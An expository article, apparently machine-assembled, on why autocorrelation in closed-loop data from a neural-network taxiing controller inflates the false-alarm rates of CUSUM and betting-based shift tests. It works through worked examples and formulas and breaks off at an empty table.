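# Temporal dependence in closed-loop data and the false-alarm guarantees of shift tests

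## Background: shift tests in a control loop and what they promise

A shift test is a statistical rule that is applied to a stream of data one observation at a time and raises an alarm when the distribution seems to have changed. Engineers run such tests alongside systems with learned components because they know how reliable a component is only from data they collected earlier, under particular conditions. The theory is part of sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that studies decisions made while data are still arriving.

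Most of that theory assumes that the observations are independent, or at least that their order carries no information. In a closed loop, the controller acts on sensor readings that its own earlier actions helped to produce, so the data violate both assumptions even when nothing is wrong with the system. A test proven to raise few false alarms on independent data may therefore raise far more in a closed loop. How serious this is depends on exactly what the proof covered, and "few false alarms" has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

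### An aircraft on a centreline

Several research groups share a small benchmark that illustrates the problem. In the flight simulator X-Plane 11, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan taxis at 5 metres per second down a runway of Grant County International Airport. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each frame, a neural network estimates the distance from the centreline (the "cross-track error", p) and the heading error θ, and a feedback controller converts the two estimates into a steering angle φ. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), the controller is φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, so an aircraft to one side of the centreline steers back towards it, more sharply the further out it is. The steering closes the loop by determining where the aircraft will be when the camera takes its next picture. According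 to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft should always track the centreline to within 1.5 metres.

Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the camera delivers ten frames a second. The experiments in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) used one frame a second, so the same number of frames would take ten times as long.

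Researchers have obtained quite different kinds of safety guarantee for this aircraft. Katz and colleagues trained a generative network on 10,000 simulator images from a 200-metre stretch of the runway, chained it to the control network, and used formal verification tools to show that the aircraft stays on the runway for every image that the generator can produce. *SAVER* (2024) took a statistical route, with noise added to the images and the position of the aircraft checked after 100 metres of taxiing. It needed 381 samples. The number comes from an inequality that bounds how far an empirical distribution strays from the true one: the chance of a gap above ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), which for ε = 0.1 first falls below 0.001 at n = 381. (The verdict was unfavourable, as it happens. With the corrupted images the aircraft could not get within 1 metre of the centreline with 90% likelihood.)

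The proof covers only images within the generator's range, and the statistical result covers only runs from the same distribution as the 381. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that light, weather and camera imperfections vary much more in operation than in the finite set of images a network learns from. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on clear-sky morning images to estimate the distance from the centreline. They then confirmed in simulation that either nightfall or a misaligned camera was enough to make the aircraft run off the runway. Neither failure would refute a guarantee like the two above, because its condition no longer held. The condition therefore needs checking while the aircraft is in service, which is the purpose of a shift test.

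In *Monitor and Recover*, Lin and Lee (2025) argue that engineers would do better to monitor the safety property itself than to test for shift, because a shift in the data often does no harm and needless flags cause alarm fatigue of the sort known from medical monitors. Luo and colleagues counter that performance can hold up while the inputs drift and then collapse suddenly, so a performance monitor may give its warning too late. I doubt that either side is right in general, but the dispute matters less here than it might seem, because a safety monitor that reads successive frames of the same run also needs a bound on its false alarms, and establishing that bound raises the same problem of dependence.

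### Sequential tests and the CUSUM rule

A sequential test decides after each observation, using only the data so far, whether to raise an alarm or continue. T is the time of the first alarm, with T = ∞ if there is none. The null is the set of data-generating laws that count as "no change" for the test. It may contain a single law, such as that of independent standard normal scores, or a large family of laws.

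An alarm is false if the condition that the operator wants to check still holds when it sounds. That condition can differ from the null, and this difference causes much of the trouble with closed loops. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the light and the camera are as they were at calibration, while the null also requires successive scores to be independent. If an aircraft is in perfect order but each score resembles the one before, the null does not hold. The test can then correctly reject the null and still raise a false alarm, because the light and the camera have not changed.

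An ordinary test loses its false-alarm guarantee when it is repeated after every frame. At ten frames a second, a monitor would run 36,000 tests an hour. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, describe a scientist who computes a p-value after each new subject and stops as soon as it drops below 5%. Each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null, but in most typical situations the scientist will eventually reject it with probability one.

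The standard remedy is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Let X_t be a score that the test computes from frame t. On an aircraft that carries a precise satellite receiver for checking, a convenient score is the network's estimate of p minus the surveyed position, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the calibration data. Start from S_0 = 0 and update

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + X_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold h. With k = 0.5, the scores 0.2, 1.4, −0.3 and 2.1 give the sums 0, 0.9, 0.1 and 1.7. While the mean of the scores is 0, the allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero. If the mean moves to 1, the sum climbs by half a unit per frame on average and soon reaches h. (This version reacts to upward shifts; a second sum on −X_t takes care of downward ones.)

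The value k = 0.5 comes from the likelihood ratio L_t, which is an observation's probability density after the change divided by its density before. For normal scores with variance 1 whose mean may jump from 0 to μ, log L_t = μ(X_t − μ/2). A CUSUM with k = μ/2, which is 0.5 when μ = 1, therefore tracks the largest log-likelihood ratio over all possible starting times of the change. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) writes the same rule in multiplicative form, M_t = L_t · max(M_{t−1}, 1). The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, R_t = L_t · (R_{t−1} + 1), instead sums the likelihood ratios over all possible starting times.

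### Three promises about false alarms

The most common promise is a lower bound on the average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before the first alarm when nothing has changed. The designer sets the threshold so that the ARL is at least some chosen number A. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he combined this constraint with a worst-case measure of the delay in detecting a real change. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts his result that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal by this standard as false alarms become rarer.

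For an ARL of A = 10,000 frames, the CUSUM with k = 0.5 needs a threshold of about h = 7.35, by a standard approximation for independent normal scores. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames last 1,000 seconds, so an operator who resets the test after each alarm will get a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

The ARL is an average, and an operator may care more about the chance of an alarm during the next run. For independent data Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, supply the missing step. The monitoring statistic keeps returning to low values, and its excursions from there are nearly independent attempts to reach the threshold, each with a small chance of success. For high thresholds the time to the first false alarm is therefore approximately exponential, and the chance of an alarm within m frames is about 1 − exp(−m/A).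 With A = 10,000 this gives:

| Time since the start | Frames | Chance of a false alarm by then |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 1% |
| 100 seconds (500 metres of taxiing) | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 16 minutes 40 seconds | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1 hour | 36,000 | 97% |

An operator who will tolerate one false alarm per hundred 100-second runs needs an ARL of about 100,000 frames, which is nearly three hours. The threshold only has to rise from about 7.35 to about 9.65, which adds roughly five frames to the detection delay after the mean shifts to 1.

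The table assumes an exponential shape, which the ARL alone does not guarantee. For example, a rule could flip a coin at the start, raise an alarm on the first frame if it lands heads, and otherwise wait until frame 20,000. Its ARL would be just over 10,000 frames, but half of all runs would begin with a false alarm. A bound on the probability of an alarm within m steps rules this out. *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) describes a strict form of this bound, which the statistician T. L. Lai proposed in 1998. It requires the probability that the first alarm falls in a window of m observations to stay below a limit, wherever the window begins. Checking only the first 1,000 frames would miss a rule that always raises an alarm at frame 10,000.

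The strictest guarantee is a bound on the probability of false alarm (PFA), the probability that a test ever raises an alarm when nothing has changed. If the PFA is at most α, the alarm probability within any horizon is also at most α, and the ARL is infinite because the test never raises an alarm with probability at least 1 − α. A long ARL, however, does not imply a small PFA. With independent normal scores, CUSUM has a PFA of 1 at every finite threshold, because enough high scores eventually occur close together by chance. A bound over a limited horizon is intermediate in strength. If the alarm probability within the first m frames is at most δ, the ARL is at least (1 − δ)m, but the probability of an alarm after frame m is not limited.

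Part of the literature uses "probability of false alarm" for a different quantity, the chance that the alarm comes before a change whose time is random. *Quickest Change Detection* refers to this quantity when it calls the probability ill-defined for a fixed but unknown change time, and it uses the mean time to false alarm instead. The PFA as used here needs no random change time, because it refers only to the case where no change ever happens.

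### Independence and exchangeability

Observations are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others, as with repeated rolls of a die. The calculations above assume that the scores are independent and all follow the same distribution.

A sequence is exchangeable if its joint distribution is the same in every order, so that nobody could tell the original record from a shuffled one. This is a weaker condition than being independent draws from one distribution, since such draws are always exchangeable but exchangeable sequences can be dependent. For example, if we draw a coin at random from a bag holding one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance, and toss it repeatedly, the tosses are exchangeable but dependent. Two heads and a tail have probability 0.08 in each possible order. But the first toss lands heads with probability 0.5, and if it does, the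 second lands heads with probability 0.68, because the first head is evidence that we drew the 80% coin.

The dependence in this example does not weaken with distance, so toss 1 is exactly as informative about toss 1,000 as about toss 2. Video frames are different because a frame has far more in common with its neighbour than with one from a minute later, and a viewer would notice if the frames were shuffled. Luo and colleagues, whose test has exchangeability as its null, note that data points from within one run may be highly correlated, so they feed their monitor a single random image from each run.

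### Betting against the null

Modern tests with a bound on the PFA are mostly based on betting. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null at odds that would be fair if the null were true. The gambler's wealth is a test martingale, which is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and has no expected growth under the null, given the past. Ramdas and Wang give the example of testing a fair coin against a coin with a 60% chance of heads. The likelihood ratio multiplies the wealth by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after a head and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after a tail. If the coin is fair, the average factor is 1.

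By Ville's inequality, a test martingale has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. If the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1. Since the gambler holds at least 1/α whenever the target is reached, the probability of reaching it is at most α. For the coin and α = 0.05, the target is 20, which 17 heads in a row would reach. In 10,000 simulated experiments, Ramdas and Wang rejected fairness if wealth reached 20 and gave up if it fell to 0.05. They rejected the fair coin 4% of the time. When the coin had a 60% chance of heads, the rule needed about 139 tosses on average, whereas the best test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 280 for comparable error rates. Luo and colleagues use a threshold of 100, so their PFA is at most 1%.

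An e-process relaxes the definition of a test martingale. It is a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at any data-dependent stopping time, under every law in the null. Ville's inequality still holds for it. Suppose the null allows any coin whose chance of heads, given all earlier tosses, never exceeds one half. If that chance is q at some toss, the toss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.8 + 0.4q on average, which is at most 1, so the wealth is an e-process for this larger null. For some nulls, no useful test martingale exists but a useful e-process does. For the exchangeable null, there are conformal test martingales, which use the ranks of new observations among old ones.

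A single bet that runs from the first frame makes a poor monitor. If the scores are normal and their mean may jump from 0 to 1, the log of the wealth falls by 0.5 per frame on average before the jump. After 10,000 such frames it is near −5,000, and a real shift would need another 17 minutes to bring the wealth back to its starting value. Shin and colleagues therefore start a new e-process at every frame and add them all up, as Shiryaev–Roberts does with likelihood ratios. They call the total an e-detector. Its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time, so if the alarm sounds when the total reaches 1/α, the ARL is at least 1/α. The proof does not require independent data, as long as each term in the sum is an e-process given the past.

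Thresholds from this theorem are valid without a calibration run, but they can be higher than necessary. For the CUSUM above, guaranteeing an ARL of at least 10,000 would require h = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 instead of 7.35. By the same approximation as before, the true ARL at that threshold is around 64,000. The higher threshold delays detection of a shift of size 1 by about four frames.

Shin and colleagues turn a bound on the ARL into a bound on the PFA by giving each new e-process a starting stake below 1, with stakes that sum to at most 1 over the infinite stream. This adds a delay that grows with the logarithm of the time already elapsed. If the bet that begins at frame j has a stake of 1/(j(j+1)), a bet that begins at frame 10,000 starts about 18 lower on the log scale than it would with a stake of 1. Making up that difference takes some 37 frames, or just under four seconds. That delay seems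 modest for a taxiing aircraft, but it has no upper limit as the stream goes on.

All these bounds hold only for laws inside the null. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, therefore calls a procedure robust to dependence only "over a stated class of processes", meaning that it stays valid for every process in that class. A sticky coin shows why the class matters. Its first toss is fair, and each later toss repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. Each toss on its own still lands heads half the time, but after a head the gambler's expected factor is 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.16, so the bet is no longer fair given the past. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then about 65%, compared with the bound of 5% that Ville's inequality gives when the bet is fair.

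## How the controller shapes the data

The sticky coin depends on its last toss by definition, but temporal dependence in a control loop has several physical causes. Retuning the controller, raising the camera's frame rate or starting a new run affects each cause differently.

### Inertia, feedback and lasting conditions

At 5 metres per second and ten frames per second, the aircraft rolls half a metre between frames. It cannot be near the left edge of the runway in one frame and near the right edge in the next, so inertia alone would make neighbouring positions similar, even with the steering locked.

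Feedback can make independent data dependent. Suppose a machine makes parts whose errors d_t are independent, and after each part an operator moves the setting by the full error in the opposite direction. The next part then has the error d_{t+1} − d_t, because the operator has corrected an error that was not going to recur. The variance doubles, and neighbouring errors have a correlation of −0.5. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, call automatic control ineffective or even harmful on independent data. It helps when a process wanders, because the process is then partly predictable.

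Some conditions, such as low sun, a wet runway or a dirty lens, last for a whole run. Suppose a dirty lens shifts the network's position estimate by an amount that is constant within a run but varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, and each frame adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. Any two errors from one run then have a correlation of 0.5, however far apart the frames are. Leaving longer gaps between frames does not reduce this correlation, because the shift changes only when a new run begins.

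The polymer resin plant that Vander Wiel and colleagues studied had all of these causes at once. It produced resin in batches in five reactors. Operators could not empty a reactor completely, so each batch contained some of the previous one, and recycled solvents carried traces over longer periods. The operators also adjusted the catalyst in response to earlier viscosity measurements, and hidden factors such as maintenance schedules affected many batches together. After separating out the effect of the catalyst and the measurement error, the researchers estimated a correlation of 0.86 between successive batches in one reactor. A car's sensor data are also correlated over a very wide range of time scales, according to Jörg Reichardt's chapter in *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022).

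### The loop in one equation

Let x_t be the aircraft's distance from the centreline at frame t, positive to the right. Before the next frame the controller moves the aircraft sideways by u_t, while wind and bumps add a push w_t, which is independent from frame to frame with mean 0 and variance σ²:

x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.

The simplest controller removes a fixed fraction k of the distance, u_t = −k·x_t. (This k is the controller's gain and has nothing to do with the allowance in the CUSUM rule. Likewise φ, from here on, is a correlation and no longer a steering angle.) Substitution gives

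x_{t+1} = (1 − k)·x_t + w_t = φ·x_t + w_t, with φ = 1 − k.

This is a first-order autoregressive model, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the last one plus fresh noise. In the steady state the variance V is constant, so V = φ²V + σ², which gives V = σ²/(1 − φ²). Multiplying the equation by x_t and averaging gives a covariance of φV between neighbouring values, so the lag-one autocorrelation is φ. The correlation between frames g steps apart is φ^g. These results require φ to lie between −1 and 1, and hence k between 0 and 2.

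| Gain k | Autocorrelation φ | Variance of the position | Frames until the correlation is below 0.05 in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 5.26σ² | 29 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33σ² | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | σ² | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.33σ² | 5 |

Without steering (k = 0), the position is a random walk and its variance grows without limit. Increasing k up to 1 reduces the dependence that inertia causes. Above 1, the controller overshoots. At k = 1.5, an aircraft 1 metre to the right of the line is on average half a metre to the left one frame later. A gain above 1 can be unintentional. The polymer plant had a rule of thumb that one more gallon of catalyst raised the viscosity by 0.75 units, but Vander Wiel and colleagues estimated 1.09. An operator who used the rule to cancel every deviation in full would have moved the viscosity by 1.45 times the deviation, a gain of 1.45.

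The gain is a gain per frame, so φ depends on the frame rate. If the aircraft halves its distance from the centreline every second, φ is 0.5 at one frame a second, 0.933 at ten and 0.993 at a hundred. Positions one second apart have a correlation of 0.5 in all three cases, and the correlation always takes about 4.3 seconds to fall below 0.05. A faster camera supplies more frames, each with less news in it. (A designer who kept k = 0.5 per frame while raising the frame rate would be building a more aggressive controller, and φ would stay at 0.5.)

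The real aircraft is less tidy. Steering turns the nose first and moves the aircraft sideways only afterwards, so its position can swing past the line even at a moderate gain. Besides, the controller works with the network's estimate, which is x_t + v_t if v_t is the perception error. The loop then becomes

x_{t+1} = φ·x_t − k·v_t + w_t.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same structure for a car that adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. In its closed-loop equation, the gain both pulls the state back to its target and multiplies the perception noise. A high gain therefore shortens the loop's memory but lets more of the camera's noise into the motion. If v_t is independent noise with the same variance as w_t, the position has a variance of 2σ² at k = 1 and 1.67σ² at k = 0.5, so the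 gain that removes the autocorrelation no longer minimizes the variance.

### How long perception errors last

Yan and colleagues assume that measurement noise is independent over time, but they model missed detections with a Markov chain, in which the chance of missing an object depends on whether the system missed it at the previous step. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) fitted such a chain to real data in *PEM*. They replayed 1,000 recorded 20-second driving scenes through the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and compared its output with annotations made twice a second. They estimated the chances of losing and regaining an object separately for each level of occlusion and each zone around the car. However, their model draws a fresh position error at every step for each object the software detects.

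Persistence also matters for safety. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated a car following another vehicle and found that the duration of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. The review *Data-driven Camera and Lidar Simulation Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes several models that predict a sensor's error from its previous error, including autoregressive ones like the equation above.

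Published values for the frame-to-frame correlation are scarce. The most concrete measurement here is a delay reported in *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026), in which a drone landed by camera while a motion-capture system recorded its true movement. The camera-based estimate of vertical speed lagged by about 0.49 seconds. When the thrust was cut, the estimated closing speed averaged 0.53 metres per second and the true one 0.27. At ten frames a second, the lag spans about five frames, and the error keeps the same sign for as long as the drone is slowing down, which depends on the controller.

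A control action can also affect the error directly. The small drone in *Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation on Ultra-low Power Autonomous Flying Nano-UAVs* (2021) used an onboard network to estimate its distance from a person. The errors depended on the drone's pitch and caused minor oscillations at the end of its approach. Since this kind of drone pitches to move forwards or backwards, its response to one error changes the next error.

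The score suggested earlier for monitoring, the network's estimate minus the surveyed position, is v_t before rescaling. If the perception errors are independent, so are the scores, however slowly the aircraft wanders. But a network may well err more on one side of the line than on the other, and then some of the autocorrelation in the aircraft's position carries over to the score. If half of the score's variance comes from the position, the score's autocorrelation is roughly half of φ, or about 0.45 at k = 0.1.

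### What "no change" should mean

The probability of a complete record of positions x, estimates y and actions u is a product of three kinds of factor, one of each per frame:

- the sensor law p(y_t | x_t), which covers the light, the lens and the network;
- the policy π(u_t | past estimates and actions), which is the controller;
- the motion law p(x_{t+1} | x_t, u_t), which covers the tyres, the wind and the runway surface.

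Conditions that last through a run, such as wet weather, are an extra variable in both the sensor law and the motion law, drawn once at the start of the run. If the calibration runs included wet and dry days in realistic proportions, another wet day does not count as a change.

If an engineer lowers the gain k from 0.5 to 0.1, the variance of the position rises about fourfold, from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ², although the sensor law and the motion law are unchanged. A test calibrated at the old gain to flag every position more than three standard deviations from the mean would then flag about 13% of frames instead of 0.27%. This increase comes from the wider spread alone and does not include any effect of the stronger autocorrelation on the false-alarm rate.

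If the operator only wants to check the light and the camera, those alarms are false. But the aircraft's safety guarantees also depend on the controller. Katz and colleagues verified one particular steering rule, and a new gain also changes the distribution of runs that the statistical guarantee depends on, so retuning voids both kinds of guarantee. Since an operator who has just changed the gain has little need for a statistical test to detect the change, it makes more sense to record controller changes in a maintenance log, verify the system again after each one, and give the shift test a null that fixes the sensor law and the motion law but leaves the policy free.

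Even then, the objection that a shift often does no harm stands. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) changed the gravity, pole length and pole mass in a simulated balancing task. For many settings, the recorded trajectories became far less likely under the training distribution, but the controller still kept the pole up. An alarm would have been correct in these cases because the motion law had changed.

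### Restarts, new targets and learning controllers

If every run begins 2 metres to the right of the centreline and k = 0.1, the expected position after t frames is 2 × 0.9^t metres, or 0.70 metres after 10 frames and 0.09 metres after 29. The early positions therefore do not follow the steady-state distribution, although none of the three laws has changed. A null hypothesis that requires the same distribution at every frame is false at the start of each run, even when the aircraft has no fault. A null hypothesis about the sensor and motion laws still holds.

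A new setpoint is a harder case. If the crew tells the controller to hold a line 1 metre to the left, the mean position moves to −1 but the laws stay the same, provided that the setpoint counts as an input to the policy. Similarly, the polymer plant switched its target viscosity from 100 to 97 or 103 units for different grades of resin, and each switch would have put a monitoring chart centred on 100 off centre. *Dynamic Distributed Monitoring Strategy for Large-Scale Nonstationary Processes* (2019) also warns that normal changes in operating conditions can distort the statistics of a closed-loop process. The definition works in these cases. But the sensor law covers every position, and the calibration data may contain hardly any pictures taken a metre to the left. If the network has always been poor there, the guarantee may fail even though the sensor law has not changed. Besides a shift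 test, the operator needs a check that the aircraft stays where the network has been tested.

Whether a controller changes policy when it switches modes depends on whether "policy" means the current mode or the rule for switching. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, built a simulated highway driver that changes from a fast mode to a cautious one when other vehicles are likely to come too close, with a margin that grows after prediction errors. Within the speed range used for training, the fast policy averaged 29.0 metres per second and the switching policy 24.2, so records from the two look quite different. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy's actions produce the future data, and that a robot can make perception easier by slowing down. They built on a time-series method that had previously been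 applied only where decisions did not influence the data. However, the switching rule is one fixed function of the past, so if it was already in place during calibration, the policy stays the same when the mode changes.

Any null that includes the policy becomes false at a learning controller's first update. If the gain k_t drifts from 0.5 to 0.1 during a run, then x_{t+1} = (1 − k_t)·x_t + w_t, and no two stretches of the record have the same distribution. But given the position and action at frame t, the next position is still x_t + u_t plus a push w_t whose distribution has not changed, even when k_t depends on everything the controller has recorded so far. A null that leaves the policy free therefore remains true while the controller learns. Testing that null requires more data, because the monitor has to know the actions and, to check the sensor law, needs a measurement of the position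 that does not come from the camera.

### Faults that feedback hides

Imagine that the camera mount slips, and that from then on the network's estimate is too high by a constant b. Leaving other perception errors aside, the estimate is y_t = x_t + b, and the controller steers by −k·y_t. Then

y_{t+1} = x_t − k·y_t + w_t + b = φ·y_t + w_t.

The estimate jumps by b when the mount slips, and its mean then decays as b·φ^t. Meanwhile the mean of the true position moves to −b·(1 − φ^t) and settles off the line by b on the other side. For b = 1 metre and k = 0.1:

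| Frames after the slip | Mean estimate (metres) | Mean true position (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.59 | −0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 30 | 0.04 | −0.96 |

With b = 1.5 metres, the aircraft would come to rest on average at Boeing's limit, although the estimates would be back near zero after three seconds. After the initial jump, the estimates obey the same equation as in a healthy loop. All the evidence they contain about the fault is in that jump between two frames, so a test that misses it cannot detect the fault later from the estimates alone. If the mount creeps instead, the estimates do not jump. A drift of 1 millimetre per frame shifts the mean estimate by only 1 centimetre at k = 0.1, but the aircraft moves off course at 1 centimetre per second and reaches the limit after two and a half minutes.

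Process engineers have known about the problem for decades. Vander Wiel and colleagues write that J. F. MacGregor was apparently the first to suggest to that community, in 1988, running monitoring charts on a process under automatic control. He also remarked that control strategies might be seen as "bandaids that hide things". In *Statistical Process Monitoring and Feedback Adjustment*, Box and Kramer (1992) explained the reasons for monitoring a process and for adjusting it, and stressed the assumptions that advocates of each approach often leave unstated.

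Tsung (2001), in *A Note on Statistical Monitoring of Engineering Controlled Processes*, explains the masking for integral control, in which the action is proportional to the sum of all past errors. This action stops changing only when the mean error is zero, so the output returns to its target after a lasting disturbance, and a chart of the output has a limited "window of opportunity" to signal. The variation moves into the control action. Under a controller that minimises the mean squared error, the output retains only the unpredictable part of the disturbance, and the variances of the output and the action add up to the disturbance's original variance.

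Tsung recommends monitoring both the action and the output, because which chart signals a shift sooner depends on the disturbance, and engineers seldom know the process well enough to choose. He simulated shifts of two standard deviations and set every chart to give a false alarm about once in 370 observations. With one positively autocorrelated disturbance, the chart of the action took 7.6 observations on average to signal, and the chart of the output took 40.9. With a negatively autocorrelated one, the action chart took 56.2 and the output chart took 2.9. *On monitoring industrial processes under feedback control* (Capaci, Vanhatalo and colleagues, 2020), which traces step and ramp disturbances through a simple controlled system, adds that separate charts may make it easier to understand how the disturbance and the controller affect the process.

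Neither chart is much use for detecting the slipped camera once the jump has passed. Tsung's disturbances act on the process itself, so the controller has to keep opposing them. In a steady crosswind, for example, the steering must average out to an equal push the other way. The slipped camera is instead a biased sensor, so once the aircraft has moved over by b, the steering averages zero again and both the estimates and the steering commands look normal.

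This matters when diagnosing a fault from the pattern of alarms. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run one monitor on the inputs of the taxiing aircraft and another on the outputs. They expect a degraded sensor to change the images but not the distribution of cross-track and heading errors, whereas a new airport should change both. An alarm on the inputs alone is therefore a reason to replace the sensor. In their simulations, their method raised an alarm after about 15 samples on average when artificial noise was added to the images, and after 22 when the images came from a new airport. A conformal martingale took 38 and 63 samples, respectively.

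Detection worked well there, but the assumption about outputs does not hold in general once the loop is closed. Noise in the estimates passes into the steering. At k = 0.5, perception noise as strong as the random pushes raises the variance of the aircraft's true position by a quarter. The slipped mount fits the expected pattern if "output" means the network's estimate, because the images change and the estimates return to normal, but the aircraft is then a metre off the centreline. The fault shows up in the estimate minus the surveyed position, which stays at b while the mount is out of place.

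## How far autocorrelation raises the false-alarm rate

On a healthy aircraft, the monitoring score has mean 0 and variance 1, as it did on the calibration data. Successive scores may still have an autocorrelation φ, whose size depends on the controller's gain and on how long perception errors last. This can make a test that adds up scores raise false alarms many times more often than its design allows, but it doesn't change the average alarm rate of a threshold on single frames. The calculations below are approximate and assume normally distributed scores from the first-order autoregressive model.

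### Where the proof fails

Suppose that a fault would raise the mean score from 0 to δ. The betting test multiplies the gambler's wealth after each frame by the likelihood ratio

L_t = exp(δX_t − δ²/2).

Ville's inequality requires each factor to have mean 1 given the past. With correlated scores, as with the sticky coin, L_t has mean 1 only overall. After a score of x, the next score has mean φx and variance 1 − φ², which makes the expected factor

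exp(δφx − δ²φ²/2).

For δ = 1 and φ = 0.5, this is 1.45 after a score of 1 and 0.54 after a score of −1. The good and bad odds average out to 1 for any one frame. They do not average out in a product, because a high score both increases the gambler's wealth and improves the odds on the next bet. Two scores with correlation φ have a sum with variance 2 + 2φ, and since exp(Z) has mean exp(v/2) when Z is normal with mean 0 and variance v, the product of the two factors has mean

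exp(δ²(1 + φ) − δ²) = exp(δ²φ).

With δ = 1 this is 1.65 at φ = 0.5 and 2.46 at φ = 0.9. Over a long run at φ = 0.5, the expected wealth grows by a factor of about 2.7 per frame although nothing has changed. A few runs with enormous wealth account for that average. In most runs the gambler loses nearly all of the wealth, because its logarithm still falls by half a unit per frame. CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure have the same problem because they use the same ratios. So does an e-detector that sums such bets, because its terms are no longer e-processes.

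The error comes from using the marginal density of each score, which ignores the scores before it. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, instead use the density of each observation given the previous one, and divide the post-change density by the pre-change density. These ratios do have mean 1 given the past. If the change affects only the constant term of the autoregression, the ratio reduces to the ordinary formula for independent data, applied to X_t − φX_{t−1} instead of X_t. Residual charts are based on this idea, which requires knowing φ.

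### Long-run variance and effective sample size

The variance of a sum of n independent scores is n. For correlated scores, every pair that lies g frames apart adds 2φ^g. Dividing the total by n and letting n grow gives the long-run variance

1 + 2(φ + φ² + φ³ + …) = (1 + φ)/(1 − φ),

which is 3 at φ = 0.5 and 19 at φ = 0.9. An average over n frames is then only as precise as an average over n(1 − φ)/(1 + φ) independent frames, and this number is the effective sample size. At φ = 0.9, a 100-second run of 1,000 frames is worth about 53 independent ones.

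A faster camera adds little independent information. In the earlier example, the aircraft halves its distance from the centreline every second. If the score has the same autocorrelation as the position, φ is 0.5 at one frame a second, and the 60 frames in a minute of data are equivalent to 20 independent ones. At ten frames a second, the minute contains 600 frames, equivalent to 20.8 independent ones. At a hundred frames a second, it contains 6,000, still equivalent to 20.8. A test designed for independent data treats all 6,000 frames as independent, so upgrading the camera can make a previously tolerable false-alarm rate unacceptable.

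The lag-one correlation can also understate the problem. If half of the score's variance comes from the aircraft's position, with φ = 0.9, and half is independent noise, the lag-one correlation is 0.45, and putting that into the formula gives a long-run variance of 2.6. But the correlation at distance g is 0.5 × 0.9^g, which starts low and decays slowly, so the true long-run variance is 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 9 = 10. An autoregression plus independent noise is a case of the ARMA(1,1) model, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous random shock. This model suits camera data better than a pure autoregression does, and one should estimate its long-run variance from many lags.

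### Approximate false-alarm rates for three tests

The simplest test averages the scores over a long window of n frames and rejects at the 5% level if the average is more than 1.96/√n from zero. At φ = 0.5 the average's true standard deviation is √3 times the 1/√n used by the test. The limit is therefore only 1.13 true standard deviations from zero, and the test rejects a healthy aircraft 26% of the time. At φ = 0.9 the false-alarm rate is 65%. Longer windows raise the rate, which at φ = 0.9 climbs from 47% with ten frames towards 65%.

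For the betting test, the log of the wealth has an average step of −δ²/2 and a long-run variance of δ²(1 + φ)/(1 − φ). A continuous random path with drift −m and variance v per unit of time has a probability of exp(−2mb/v) of ever rising by b. With b = log(1/α), the δ cancels, and a nominal PFA of α becomes roughly

α^((1−φ)/(1+φ)).

For a test with a guaranteed false-alarm rate of 1%, the formula gives an actual rate of about 22% at φ = 0.5 and 78% at φ = 0.9. For the sticky coin, whose tosses have a correlation of 0.8, it gives 72% when the guaranteed rate is 5%, while the true rate is about 65%.

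The formula gives only the exponent and omits a multiplying factor, which matters more for larger bets. For δ = 1 this factor is roughly one half, so the true probabilities are nearer 10% and 40%. The figure for independent scores also falls, from 1% to about 0.56%, so the proportional increase at φ = 0.5 stays about the same.

| φ | Long-run variance | Independent frames that 1,000 frames are worth | False-alarm rate of a 5% mean test | PFA of a 1% betting test (exponent only) |
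|---|---|---|---|---|
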